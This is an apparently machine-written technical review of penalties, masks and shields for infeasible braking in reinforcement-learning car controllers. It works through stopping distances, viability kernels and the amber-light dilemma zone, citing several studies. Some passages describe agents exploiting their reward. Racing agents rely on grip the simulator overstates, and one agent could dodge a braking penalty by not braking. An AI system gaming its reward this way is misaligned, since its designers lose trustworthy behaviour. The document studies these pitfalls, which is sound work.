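# Infeasible-braking penalties in learned vehicle control, compared with hard constraints and shields

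## How a learning agent controls a car's brakes

A car is approaching a junction at 15 m/s (54 km/h) when the traffic light turns amber. Its controller, the software that sets the throttle and brakes, can either stop the car before the line or let it cross before the light turns red. If the car is already close to the line, it can only cross, because the brakes cannot stop it in the remaining distance. If the controller brakes anyway, the car slows but still crosses the line, late and possibly on red. This is an example of infeasible braking, which means braking to stop before a given point when the available deceleration is too low to do so.

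Engineers who write a controller by hand can include a rule that checks for infeasible braking. A controller trained by reinforcement learning has no obvious place for such a rule, because it learns its behaviour by trial and error. Designers can subtract a penalty from the score that the controller learns to maximise, or they can block infeasible commands before they reach the brakes. How well either method works depends on how the controller chooses a braking command and how much distance the car needs to stop.

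### State, action and reward

In reinforcement learning, the controller is called the agent, and it acts in short time steps. At each step the agent receives the state, a list of numbers that describes the situation, and picks an action. The simulator (or the road) then produces the next state and a reward, a single number that scores the step. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward.

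In *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections*, Kumar, Mishra and colleagues (2025) trained an agent of this kind to drive a car straight through a junction with traffic lights. The agent's state has five entries: the car's speed, the difference in speed between the car and the vehicle in front (the leader), the gap to the leader, the distance to the stop line, and the colour of the signal. If the car above has no leader and is 40 m from the line, the relevant entries are its speed (15 m/s), the distance to the line (40 m) and the signal colour (amber).

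At each step, the agent chooses one number, the car's acceleration over the next 0.04 seconds, from −4 to +2 m/s². The lower limit is the maximum deceleration, the hardest the vehicle may brake. Kumar and colleagues separately set a comfortable deceleration, the rate that passengers accept, at 2 m/s². The simulator multiplies the chosen acceleration by 0.04 s and adds the result to the speed, so one step of maximum braking slows the car by 0.16 m/s. At 15 m/s, the car travels about 0.6 m during that step. Stopping from that speed takes 94 consecutive steps of maximum braking, or 188 of comfortable braking. Stopping is therefore a long series of small choices rather than a single action. The agent can reverse any of these choices a moment later, so whether one braking action counts as an attempt to stop is partly a matter of interpretation.

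Other projects define the action differently. The car-following agent in *Knowledge-Data-Dual-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control in Mixed Traffic* (2026) issues an acceleration between −5 and +5 m/s² every 0.1 s. In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026), the action ranges from −1 for full braking to +1 for full throttle. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the driving simulator CARLA, also lists agents with a separate brake output and agents with no brake output, which slow down by easing the throttle. The agents in *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving* (2026) choose from a finite set of actions rather than a continuous range. The choice matters for infeasible braking because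 designers can compare a command in m/s² directly with the deceleration a stop would need, whereas a command of "60 per cent brake" first requires a model of its effect on that vehicle on that road.

Kumar and colleagues compute the reward as a weighted sum of terms for obedience to the signal, the gap to the vehicle ahead, the time left before hitting it at current speeds, the size of the acceleration, the jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) and the speed limit. A collision brings a large negative reward and ends the trial. The signal term includes the penalty for braking at amber when the car is already too close to the line to stop, but the agent receives only the total reward, so the other terms also affect what it does at the light.

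The acceleration term, for example, equals −√(b/4) when the car brakes at a rate b, and its weight is 0.3. A step of comfortable braking therefore lowers the reward by 0.21, and a step of maximum braking lowers it by 0.30.

### Return and discounting

Training does not aim at the highest reward for the current step. It aims at the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

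G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ the reward for the next, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1; Kumar and colleagues set it at 0.99. With steps of 0.04 s, a reward one second away (25 steps) keeps 78 per cent of its weight, a reward three seconds away 47 per cent, and a reward ten seconds away 8 per cent. The length of the step matters as much as γ. With steps of 0.1 s and the same γ, a reward three seconds away would keep 74 per cent of its weight.

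The acceleration term penalizes maximum braking more than gentle braking at each step. Over a whole stop from 15 m/s, however, the hard stop has the lower total penalty without discounting, because it takes half the time: 94 steps at 0.30 add up to 28, while 188 steps at 0.21 add up to 40. With γ = 0.99, the totals are 18.3 for the hard stop and 18.0 for the gentle one, so this term alone gives the agent almost no reason to stop gently. A designer who looked only at the penalty for a single step could miss this. The arithmetic leaves out jerk and every other term, so it does not predict how the trained car brakes.

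Return also matters because a bad decision may bring no penalty until later, and training has to link that penalty to the earlier action. An agent that holds its speed for one second too long at amber loses no reward during that second but ends it 15 m nearer to the line. *Biased-Attention Guided Risk Prediction for Safe Decision-Making at Unsignalized Intersections* (2025) describes the same difficulty with collisions, where a wrong decision may do no immediate harm and a reasonable decision a little later may then end in a crash. The paper lists the common reliance on rare, catastrophic collision penalties among the field's unsolved problems.

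### How the agent learns

An untrained agent has not yet learned how to respond to an amber light. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) explains that an agent typically explores at random and executes undesired actions many times before it learns how to earn the highest reward. At a junction, those actions include braking when the car cannot stop in time, running red lights and hitting the car in front, which is a good reason to train in simulation.

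In each trial, Kumar and colleagues drew a leader's trajectory at random from a training set and had the agent follow the leader until the trajectory ended or the cars collided. The set held 95 trajectories recorded by drones over a junction in Athens and 200 generated by a random process. The researchers included the artificial ones because recordings of ordinary traffic contain few emergencies, and an agent that has never needed its maximum deceleration may handle it badly. They kept another 63 recorded trajectories for testing. During training they also added random noise to every action, a lot at first and less later, so that the agent would try accelerations its current policy did not favour.

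They used two actor-critic algorithms, DDPG and SAC. Actor-critic methods train two kinds of neural network together. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the return that will follow a given action in a given state. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) introduced DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), in which the actor outputs a single action for each state. Training shifts that action in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced SAC, in which the actor outputs a probability distribution over actions. Training favours both a high return and a widely spread distribution.

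The critic learns from a store of past steps. Training moves its estimate for each step toward the reward received plus γ times its estimate for the next step. A penalty therefore lowers the estimate for the step where it occurs, and later updates lower the estimates for the preceding steps in turn, back to the decision that led to the penalty. The actor then shifts away from the actions whose estimates have dropped.

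A penalty affects the brakes only by changing the reward, which changes the critic's estimates, which in turn change the actor. In states that training seldom visited, the estimates may be poor and the actor may brake infeasibly despite the penalty. When training ends, designers usually keep only the actor. In *How to Brake?*, a study of learned emergency braking for the middle car of three, Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2025) note that such policies are typically networks of two to four layers, small enough to run on a vehicle's own hardware. The actor takes in numbers describing the state and outputs an acceleration, without using the reward function or its penalty.

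Training does not always succeed. Lillicrap and colleagues tried DDPG on a racing game in which the agent controlled acceleration, braking and steering. Some training runs produced a policy that could complete a circuit, but others failed to learn anything sensible. Haarnoja and colleagues later called DDPG extremely brittle and reported that SAC performed much the same from one random starting point to another. Those comparisons come from simulated robot tasks and do not establish which algorithm is better for a given car. At the junction, Kumar and colleagues found that both algorithms coped with the critical scenarios they tried, and that DDPG gave the smoother acceleration.

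### The distance a stop needs

Suppose that a car at speed v brakes with a constant deceleration b. It comes to rest after v/b seconds. Its speed falls evenly from v to zero over that time, so its average speed is v/2, and it covers (v/2) × (v/b) = v²/2b. If a reaction delay T passes before the brakes act, the car first covers vT at full speed. The stopping distance is the sum of the two parts:

d = vT + v²/2b

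The formula gives four distances for the car at 15 m/s, because each of the two decelerations that Kumar and colleagues use is combined with either their reaction time of 1.5 s or no reaction time.

| | Comfortable deceleration, 2 m/s² | Maximum deceleration, 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Delay of 1.5 s | 22.5 + 56.25 = 78.75 m | 22.5 + 28.1 = 50.6 m |
| No delay | 56.25 m | 28.1 m |

The longest stopping distance is nearly three times the shortest, for the same car at the same speed. With 40 m left, the car can stop before the line only if it brakes at maximum deceleration with no delay.

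Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a small error in speed can change the stopping distance considerably. At 16 m/s, the stopping distance rises from 78.75 m to 88 m. The car can also lose the room to stop within a few time steps. At 80 m from the line, it can barely stop in time at comfortable deceleration with the full delay, and three time steps later, at 78.2 m, it no longer can.

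The right value for the delay depends on the vehicle. A delay of 1.5 s is a customary allowance for a human driver, who has to notice the light and move a foot. In Kumar and colleagues' simulator, the chosen acceleration changes the car's speed at the next update, so the car has no such delay and the 1.5 s in their stopping distance works as a safety margin. *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* (2025) reports that most reinforcement-learning models of driving also apply the action at once. In its own model, the actual acceleration moves only a fraction of the way towards the requested one at each step. Wang and colleagues instead make the following cars wait a fixed time before braking, to account for how long a warning from the front car takes to arrive.

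Real cars fall between the two rows of the table. At 15 m/s, each tenth of a second of delay adds 1.5 m to the stopping distance. An agent trained in a simulator without delay also learns to begin braking at the wrong moment. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) cites work in which fixed or random action delays degraded performance when training did not account for them.

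### Penalise, forbid or intercept

Once designers have decided which braking commands are infeasible, they can penalize, mask or intercept them. A penalty lowers the return for such a command, so the agent learns to avoid it, but nothing stops the command if the agent still issues it. Masking removes the unsafe accelerations from the range before the agent picks one. Interception uses a component between the agent and the brakes that swaps an unsafe command for a safe one (replacement) or moves it to the nearest safe value (projection).

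A penalty is a soft constraint, meaning a safety requirement that is included in the learning objective but that the agent can still break. A hard constraint is one that no executed action may break. Masking or interception can enforce it, and a component that does either is called a shield. According to Krasowski and colleagues, guaranteeing a hard constraint requires a model of the car and its surroundings that covers everything relevant to safety. A penalty needs no such model in principle, but a penalty for infeasible braking does need a stopping distance, which depends on a deceleration and a delay. Designers can also combine the methods. Kumar and colleagues penalise infeasible braking at amber lights and override the agent with maximum braking when the gap to the vehicle ahead becomes too small.

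## What makes a braking action infeasible

"Infeasible" can describe several different faults in a braking command. The car may be unable to brake as hard as the controller asks, or it may brake as asked and still not stop in time. An action may do no immediate harm but leave the car too fast and too close to stop. People also sometimes call a command infeasible when the car can stop, but only by braking more harshly than passengers accept. A penalty works for some of these faults and makes others worse, so a designer has to tell them apart.

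### Four conditions

Take a car at speed v and a distance d from the point where it should stop, and leave out any reaction delay for now. Write b for the maximum deceleration, c for the comfortable deceleration and u for the deceleration the agent requests. Solving the braking-distance formula for the deceleration gives the constant rate that would stop the car exactly at the point:

a = v²/2d

Each of the four cases has its own condition. The examples use a car at 15 m/s with c = 2 and b = 4 m/s².

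| Case | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Command beyond the vehicle's limit | u > b | The agent requests 6 m/s² and the car brakes at 4 |
| Infeasible braking | u > 0 and a > b | 20 m left: a stop needs 5.6 m/s² |
| Action that leads to a state with no escape | a ≤ b now, a > b after the step | 28.5 m left: the agent holds its speed for 0.04 s |
| Harsh but possible stop | c < a ≤ b | 40 m left: a stop needs 2.8 m/s² |

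A braking command beyond the vehicle's limit does little damage by itself. The vehicle clips the command, meaning that it brakes as hard as it can. A car 40 m from the line that is told to brake at 6 m/s² brakes at 4 m/s² instead and still stops after 28 m. Many simulators prevent such commands by capping the agent's action range at the maximum deceleration. But a range that is right for a dry road may be too wide for a wet one, and the vehicle will then clip some commands again.

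Whether braking is infeasible depends on the car's state and the goal, and hardly at all on how hard the agent brakes. For example, at 20 m from the line, gentle braking at 1 m/s² meets the condition for infeasibility just as full braking does.

In the third row, unlike in the others, the action at fault can be something other than braking. Holding a constant speed for one more step can be enough to lose the last chance of stopping. A penalty on braking commands alone does not apply to this step, only to the braking that follows. The agent may learn from that penalty to brake earlier, but it can also avoid the penalty by not braking.

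Harsh braking is a matter of comfort, which the acceleration and jerk terms of a reward already address. If a designer puts the comfortable deceleration into a formula meant to identify impossible stops, the formula treats some possible stops as impossible. For the car at 15 m/s, the boundary moves from 28.1 m to 56.25 m. The penalty then discourages the car from stopping when the available distance is between these two values, even though it can stop.

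### The viability kernel

It might seem enough to forbid any action that causes a collision at the next step. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, explain why this fails: a car can be in a state that is not yet a collision but from which every possible course of action ends in one. They rely on a concept from viability theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how systems can stay within limits. The viability kernel is the set of states from which at least one way of controlling the system avoids failure for ever. A car that leaves the kernel fails within a finite time, whatever its controller does next. (Massiani and colleagues use the kernel to ask how large a penalty for failure must be.)

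For a stationary obstacle straight ahead, a few lines of algebra give the kernel. Failure means reaching the obstacle while still moving. If d is at least v²/2b, the car can brake at b until it stops, and it stops in time. Now suppose that d is less than v²/2b. No controller can take speed off faster than b, so after t seconds the car is moving at v − bt or more. By the time v/b it has therefore covered at least v²/2b, which is more than d, and it has hit the obstacle. The kernel is exactly the set of states where

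d ≥ v²/2b

With a maximum deceleration of 4 m/s², the boundary moves from 28.1 m at 15 m/s to 112.5 m at 30 m/s.

In these terms, braking is infeasible when the car is outside the kernel, and the action that leaves no escape is the one that takes the car across the kernel's boundary. The kernel depends on what counts as failure. Unlike an obstacle, a stop line is something a car may cross at some times and not at others, and this difference creates the dilemma zone at an amber light.

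### Feasible now and feasible for ever

It is hard to compute whether a car can avoid failure for ever, so designers often check only the next few steps. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) examines the effect of this substitution. It defines a state as initially feasible if some policy satisfies the short check from there, and as endlessly feasible if every policy that keeps passing the check also keeps the car in initially feasible states. The largest endlessly feasible region that any check can produce is the viability kernel, the set of all states from which some policy avoids failure for ever.

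In the emergency-stop example, a car approaches a stationary obstacle and chooses a deceleration between 0 and 10 m/s² every 0.1 s. The reward at each step is minus the square of the deceleration, so the controller brakes as little as the constraint allows. The real constraint is that the distance to the obstacle never falls below zero.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s and needs about 5 m to stop, and its controller checks only the next two steps. At 4 m from an obstacle, a collision is unavoidable, but the state passes the check because the car covers at most 2 m in two steps. At 6 m, the car could still stop, but the controller coasts because coasting passes the check and earns a better reward than braking. It keeps coasting until the car is 1 m from the obstacle, still travelling at 10 m/s, where the check first has no solution.

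Yang and colleagues found this pattern when they simulated model predictive control, a method that computes a new plan at every step. With a short check, some cars that started inside the kernel crashed. As they lengthened the check, the set of states that passed it shrank, and the set from which the controller avoided a crash grew. At ten steps, both sets nearly matched the kernel.

Yang and colleagues required d ≥ v²/2b, instead of d ≥ 0, at the present step and the next one. Because v²/2b is the full distance needed to stop, no later steps need checking. They also wrote the condition as d ≥ kv² and varied k. A value of k = 0.05 matches their maximum deceleration of 10 m/s², while k = 0.5 describes a car that can brake at only 1 m/s² and requires 50 m instead of 5 m at a speed of 10 m/s. The simulated car began to slow at once with k = 0.5, but held its speed for a time first with k = 0.05.

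The kernel describes what the best possible controller could do, and a learned policy may do worse. Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a policy with a ten-step check, and tested it during training. After 10 rounds, it avoided a crash from only a small set of states, and cars that started fast crossed the boundary. After 10,000 rounds, the set was close to that of model predictive control. A car may therefore be physically able to stop even when the policy driving it cannot stop it. The stopping-distance formula detects only the failures that physics makes unavoidable.

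### Friction, slope, load and delay

The boundary is only as accurate as the value of b. On a level road, the tyres can slow a car by at most μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road and g is 9.81 m/s², so every maximum deceleration in a simulation assumes a minimum μ. Yang and colleagues use 10 m/s², which requires a μ of 1.02. Wang and colleagues let the middle of their three vehicles brake at 7 m/s² and the other two at 6 m/s², which requires 0.71 and 0.61. Kumar and colleagues use 4 m/s² at their junction, which requires only 0.41. For a car travelling at 15 m/s, the boundary ranges from 11 m if b is 10 m/s² to 28 m if b is 4 m/s².

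On a slope, gravity helps or hinders. If θ is the angle of the road, positive uphill and negative downhill, the limit set by the tyres becomes

b = g(μ cos θ + sin θ)

The table gives the distance needed to stop from 15 m/s. The coefficients are round figures chosen to cover a wide range, not measurements of particular roads.

| Friction coefficient | Maximum deceleration, level | Level road | 5 per cent downhill | Level road, brakes act after 0.3 s |
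|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.8 m/s² | 14.3 m | 15.3 m | 18.8 m |
| 0.5 | 4.9 m/s² | 22.9 m | 25.5 m | 27.4 m |
| 0.2 | 2.0 m/s² | 57.3 m | 76.5 m | 61.8 m |

Friction affects stopping distance the most. The delay adds 4.5 m on any surface, but the slope adds 1 m where grip is good and 19 m where it is poor, because with poor grip gravity cancels a quarter of the small deceleration the tyres can provide.

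Friction is also the quantity that a learning agent is least likely to observe. Kumar and colleagues give their agent a state of five numbers, none of which describes the road surface. A car travelling at 15 m/s, 20 m from an obstacle, can stop in time only if the friction coefficient is at least 0.57, but the agent's state is the same whether or not it is. A penalty that assumes one fixed deceleration will therefore be wrong in one of the two cases.

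The formula for b omits load because a heavier vehicle presses harder on the road and gains grip in proportion. Load matters when the brakes reach their maximum force before the tyres reach the limit of their grip. For example, a bus whose brakes can produce 60 kilonewtons can slow at 5 m/s² when empty, at 12 tonnes, and stop from 15 m/s in 22.5 m. Full, at 18 tonnes, it can slow at only 3.3 m/s² and needs 33.75 m. In *PriEco-DRL*, a study of electric buses, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) note that speed-planning models can include both the gradient and a mass that varies with the number of passengers.

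A delay before the brakes respond increases the distance a car needs to stop, but only if the car has not already begun to brake. Whether the car can stop therefore depends on what the controller requested a moment ago, as well as on distance and speed. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s and its brakes engage after a delay of 1.5 s, with 56.25 m remaining. If it brakes at 2 m/s², it will stop exactly at the line. A penalty that recalculates the stopping distance at every step, with the full delay included, gives 78.75 m and so punishes the car for a stop that will succeed.

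### Racing agents that learned infeasible speeds

Cornering also uses grip, which leaves less for braking. A car on a bend of radius R needs a sideways acceleration of v²/R, so it cannot hold the bend at more than √(μgR). To slow from v₁ to v₂ within s metres before the bend, it needs v₁² − v₂² to be no more than 2bs, with v₂ = 0 for a stop. A speed profile, the list of speeds a driver chooses along the track, is infeasible if it exceeds either limit.

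Evans (2023), in *Accelerating Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing*, found that agents trained to race learn such profiles. He simulated one-tenth-scale cars. At each step, the agent received distances to the track walls from a laser scanner and chose a steering angle and a speed. The reward rose with speed along the track and fell with distance from the centre line, plus 1 for finishing a lap and minus 1 for crashing. Evans then varied the top speed the agent could choose and counted how many of 50 test laps it finished.

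| Top speed | 4 m/s | 5 m/s | 6 m/s | 7 m/s | 8 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laps completed | 92% | 66% | 38% | 4% | 2% |

The agents drove at close to top speed almost everywhere. Those limited to 6 m/s averaged 5.8 m/s on the laps they finished. A conventional controller on the same track slowed smoothly for the bends and sped up on the straights.

In *High-speed Autonomous Racing using Trajectory-aided Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Evans, Engelbrecht and Jordaan (2023) examined how the cars completed their laps by measuring slip angle, the angle between the direction a car points and the direction it moves. Agents with a top speed of 6 m/s regularly exceeded 15 degrees and at times passed 30, so they were sliding through much of the lap. In the simulator, a tyre's sideways force grows in proportion to slip, which is accurate only up to about 8 degrees, so the agents had learned to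 rely on grip that real tyres would not provide.

The crash penalty failed to prevent this, perhaps partly because it was so small. The penalty was 1, while a completed lap in one of Evans's training runs earned a total reward of about 220. An agent that crashed mainly lost the reward it would have earned on the rest of the lap. When Evans removed the speed and centre-line terms and kept only the rewards for finishing and crashing, the agent mostly drove very slowly, at 2 to 3 m/s, and completed many laps. The speed term seems to have taught the agents to drive too fast.

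Two remedies helped. Evans and colleagues rewarded the agent for choosing a speed and steering angle close to those of a conventional planner, which raised the share of laps completed at a top speed of 8 m/s from zero to 40 per cent. In his dissertation, Evans also let the agent steer while a friction model set the speed, and reported that this design completed every lap. The two results come from different experiments, so they do not show how much better the calculated speed is. All of this work on speed used simulation and a single learning algorithm, and the agents failed by exceeding the available grip in corners, not by running out of distance to stop. The work is still relevant to braking, because an agent that holds its speed until the bend brakes too late, as does one that coasts past the last point where it could stop.

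### When the car cannot stop but should still brake

Suppose that a stationary lorry blocks the road 20 m ahead of a car at 15 m/s, and that the maximum deceleration is 4 m/s². The car needs 28.1 m to stop, so it is outside the viability kernel and any braking is infeasible. Braking is nevertheless the right thing to do. At full braking, the speed at impact is

√(v² − 2bd) = √(225 − 160) ≈ 8.1 m/s

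Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so the car hits the lorry with 29 per cent (65/225) of the energy it would have had without braking.

Full braking over a distance d leaves a fraction 1 − d/D of the car's kinetic energy, where D is the distance needed to stop. The benefit of braking therefore shrinks gradually as the car starts closer to the lorry, with no jump at the boundary of the kernel. From 28 m, just outside the kernel, the car hits the lorry at 1 m/s (about walking pace) with full braking and at 54 km/h without braking. Yet a penalty for infeasible braking jumps at the boundary, from zero at 28.2 m to its full value at 28 m.

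How an agent resolves this depends on the rest of the reward. Suppose that a collision carries a fixed penalty C at any speed, that each step of infeasible braking carries a penalty p, and that nothing else counts. With steps of 0.04 s and a discount factor of 0.99, coasting into the lorry takes 33 steps and gives a total discounted penalty of 0.72C. Full braking takes 43 steps and gives a total of 0.65C plus 35p. Braking helps under this reward only by postponing the crash, and full braking beats coasting only if C is more than about 500 times p. A collision penalty that grows with impact speed removes much of the problem, because slowing down then directly reduces the penalty.

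Yang and colleagues' training method goes further and reverses the penalty. Their policy learns to maximize reward inside the feasible region, but outside it, training ignores the reward and teaches the policy to reduce v²/2b − d, the amount by which the car's stopping distance exceeds the distance available. When the car is heading towards an obstacle, the policy therefore learns to brake as hard as possible in the same states where an infeasible-braking penalty would discourage it.

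Full braking is not always the least harmful choice either, as Wang and colleagues show in a scenario with three vehicles spaced only 5 to 10 m apart. The front vehicle makes an emergency stop. The middle vehicle, which the policy controls, begins to brake after 0.5 s, and the rear vehicle after 0.8 s, having travelled about 16 m. If the middle vehicle brakes fully, it avoids the front vehicle but brakes harder and stops sooner than the rear vehicle, which then hits it at a higher relative speed.

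Wang and colleagues measure harm by the square of the relative speed at impact, weighted by the vehicles' masses, and penalize the agent with a similar term in the reward. They simulated 10,000 random cases with speeds between 18 and 22 m/s. The table compares full braking, a formula that picks the best constant deceleration, and two hybrid methods, which predict the harm from a learned policy and from the formula and use whichever is predicted to do less. One hybrid's policy was trained with SAC and the other's with PPO (proximal policy optimization), which limits how far the policy can change in one update.

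| Braking by the middle vehicle | Cases with a collision | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| Full braking | 93.9% | 33.6 |
| Best constant deceleration | 85.2% | 9.9 |
| Hybrid with SAC | 59.0% | 5.7 |
| Hybrid with PPO | 59.7% | 5.6 |

Even with the better methods, the vehicle collides in more than half the cases, but these methods reduce harm by 83 per cent compared with full braking. In one case, the PPO policy speeds up to gain distance from the vehicle behind, then applies maximum braking.

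A policy can collide less often and still cause more harm. In a separate test of 5,000 cases, Wang and colleagues used a policy whose training they had stopped early. On its own, it collided in 75 per cent of cases, compared with 85 per cent for the formula, but caused more harm on average (12.2 against 9.9). A reward that only counted collisions would have scored this policy above the formula.

The advantage over full braking was found in simulation and depends on the set-up. The middle vehicle has stronger brakes than the last one, which makes full braking look especially bad, and it knows the speeds, gaps and braking limits of both neighbours by radio. For reward design more generally, a yes-or-no test of whether an agent can stop does not rank its options when a collision is unavoidable, even though some are better than others.

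Penalizing infeasible braking therefore makes sense only where not stopping is acceptable. Suppose the car is on the road at 15 m/s, 20 m from a stop line, with time left on the amber light and an empty junction beyond. If it keeps its speed, it crosses the line after 1.3 s. If it brakes fully, it crosses the line after 1.7 s at 8 m/s and stops 8 m inside the junction. Here the penalty rightly discourages the agent from braking. But the distance, speed and maximum deceleration are the same as in the lorry example, so a penalty based only on those three numbers cannot distinguish the two situations.

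## Stopping or going at an amber light

A driver can sometimes carry on at an amber light, unlike when a stationary lorry is ahead. *Agents for Traffic Simulation* (Kesting, Treiber and Helbing, 2008) describes the law as requiring drivers to stop at amber if it is safe to do so. A driver who is too close to stop safely may therefore cross, and a controller that does not brake in that situation is acting correctly. This makes amber the standard case for a penalty on infeasible braking.

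*A Review on Drivers' Red Light Running Behaviour Predictions* (Komol, Pinnow and colleagues, 2022) reports that a sudden stop at amber can lead to a rear-end collision, while running the red can lead to a right-angle collision with crossing traffic. Rear-end collisions often cause only minor injuries such as whiplash. Right-angle collisions tend to be worse, and in a 2006 Florida study about 45 per cent of them injured or killed someone. A controller that never braked at amber would avoid the rear-end collisions caused by sudden stops there, but risk the more serious right-angle ones.

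### The dilemma zone

Sometimes neither stopping nor going works at an amber light. Gazis, Herman and Maradudin (1960), in *The Problem of the Amber Signal Light in Traffic Flow*, used theory and traffic observations to study how a badly timed amber phase affects motorists. The analysis depends on two distances, measured from the stop line when the light turns amber.

One is the shortest distance in which the car can stop. For a speed v, a reaction delay T and a deceleration b, it is the stopping distance

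d_stop = vT + v²/2b

The other is the longest distance from which the car can reach the line before red. If the amber lasts τ seconds and the car keeps its speed, this is

d_go = vτ

A car can stop if it is at least d_stop from the line, and it can pass if it is no farther away than d_go. When d_stop is the larger of the two, a car between them can do neither, and this stretch of road is the dilemma zone. When d_go is larger, a car between them can do either, and the stretch is a zone of free choice. The dilemma disappears when the amber is long enough to make the two distances equal:

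τ = T + v/2b

A viability kernel gives the same result. If failure means entering the junction on red, the kernel contains every state from which the car can still stop before the line or cross it in time. The dilemma zone is the set of states between these two groups, from which the car can do neither.

These formulas count a car as having passed once it reaches the line. A stricter version requires it to clear the junction before red, so it must also cover the width of the junction, w, and its own length, L. The longest passing distance falls to vτ − w − L, and the amber has to last

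τ = T + v/2b + (w + L)/v

*Polling-systems-based Autonomous Vehicle Coordination in Traffic Intersections with No Traffic Signals* (2016) derives this duration, without the reaction delay, by considering a car that is just too close to stop and drives through at full speed.

In *A review of the yellow interval dilemma*, Liu, Herman and Gazis (1996) report that the formula from the 1960 paper can eliminate the dilemma at a given junction for cars approaching at the speed limit. Faster cars can still face it. An amber of 5.25 s is exactly long enough for a car at 15 m/s with a delay of 1.5 s and a deceleration of 2 m/s². At 20 m/s, the same car covers 105 m during the amber but needs 130 m to stop, so the dilemma zone is 25 m long.

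Traffic researchers also use "dilemma zone" more loosely. *Investigating Personalized Driving Behaviors in Dilemma Zones* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a Type I zone, where a driver can neither stop comfortably nor pass safely, from a Type II zone, where drivers are undecided. The formulas above describe Type I. Drivers in a Type II zone may hesitate even when they could stop comfortably or pass safely. This zone conventionally runs from about 5.5 to 2.5 seconds' travel from the line, or 82.5 to 37.5 m at 15 m/s.

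In a driving simulator, Qin and colleagues had four volunteers each make 30 approaches to a light that turned amber in the Type II zone. The drivers pressed a button to record whether they would stop or go. One chose to go in 70 per cent of approaches and another in 23 per cent. On average, they took between 0.8 and 1.0 s to decide. Four people are too few to describe drivers in general, but the results show that people can respond very differently to much the same situation.

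### Three seconds of amber at 15 m/s

A car at 15 m/s covers 45 m during a 3 s amber. Whether it faces a dilemma depends on which of the four stopping distances applies.

| Deceleration and delay | Stopping distance | Result with 3 s of amber | Amber that removes the dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable, 2 m/s², delay of 1.5 s | 78.75 m | Dilemma zone from 45 to 78.75 m | 5.25 s |
| Comfortable, 2 m/s², no delay | 56.25 m | Dilemma zone from 45 to 56.25 m | 3.75 s |
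| Maximum, 4 m/s², delay of 1.5 s | 50.6 m | Dilemma zone from 45 to 50.6 m | 3.4 s |
| Maximum, 4 m/s², no delay | 28.1 m | Free choice from 28.1 to 45 m | 1.9 s |

The dilemma zone is almost 34 m long in the first row, less than 6 m long in the third, and absent in the last. These rows differ only in their assumptions about delay and braking, with the road, the car's speed and the light unchanged.

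A car 60 m from the line is well inside the dilemma zone in the first row, and if it keeps its speed it enters the junction one second after the light turns red. A human driver who takes 1.5 s to react has 37.5 m left when the brakes engage and must then brake at 3 m/s², which is uncomfortable but possible. An automated car that brakes at once needs only 1.9 m/s², which is within the comfortable limit. A penalty based on the first row would discourage the automated car from making that stop.

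On a slippery road, where the tyres can slow the car by only about 2 m/s² and stopping takes at least 57 m, the dilemma can be real even without a delay. From 50 m, a car that keeps its speed reaches the line 0.3 s after the light turns red. A car that brakes fully reaches it 1.9 s after red, at 5 m/s, and stops 7 m inside the junction. Both cars enter on red, but the one that kept its speed enters sooner, when crossing traffic has had less time to start moving. The braking car would be moving more slowly if there were a collision.

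The car may also be able to accelerate. *Optimal Driving Under Traffic Signal Uncertainty* (2022) calculates the longest passing distance for a car that accelerates at its maximum allowed rate until it reaches the speed limit. With an acceleration of 2 m/s² and a limit of 60 km/h, the car at 15 m/s can pass from 49.3 m away instead of 45 m. This reduces the dilemma zone in the third row from 5.6 m to 1.3 m. If the limit is 54 km/h, the car is already travelling at the limit, so its passing distance stays at 45 m. The paper assumes that the amber lasts long enough for every car either to enter before red or to stop, which avoids the dilemma.

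Requiring the car to clear the junction has the opposite effect. If the junction is 15 m wide and the car is 5 m long, the longest passing distance falls from 45 to 25 m. Even a car that brakes at 4 m/s² without delay then has a dilemma zone from 25 to 28.1 m.

A car can also put itself in a dilemma by switching between braking and going. Suppose that a car on the slippery road is 44 m from the line when the light changes. It can't stop in time, but it can pass with 1 m to spare. If it brakes as hard as it can for one second, it slows to 13 m/s and has 30 m left. It can now cover only 26 m before red, and it needs more than 40 m to stop, so it can no longer do either in time.

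A controller that decides once, when the light changes, and keeps to that decision avoids this problem. A learning agent that picks a new acceleration every 0.04 s can change its decision at each step unless its designers prevent it. It may also lack the information to judge whether it can still pass. Kumar and colleagues give their agent the colour of the signal but not how long it has been amber.

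### The rule used in traffic simulation

Before researchers trained controllers to make this choice, traffic simulations used an explicit rule. In the version that Kesting and colleagues describe, the simulated driver works out how hard the car would have to brake when the light turns amber. If the deceleration does not exceed a chosen safe value, the car stops. Otherwise it ignores the light and drives on at the same speed. With the constant deceleration that would stop the car exactly at the line, the rule is to stop if

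v²/2d ≤ b_safe

where d is the distance to the line and b_safe is the safe deceleration.

To stop the car, the simulation places a stationary virtual vehicle at the line. The model that normally keeps the simulated car behind other traffic then brings it to rest there, so the programmer does not need a separate braking routine for traffic lights.

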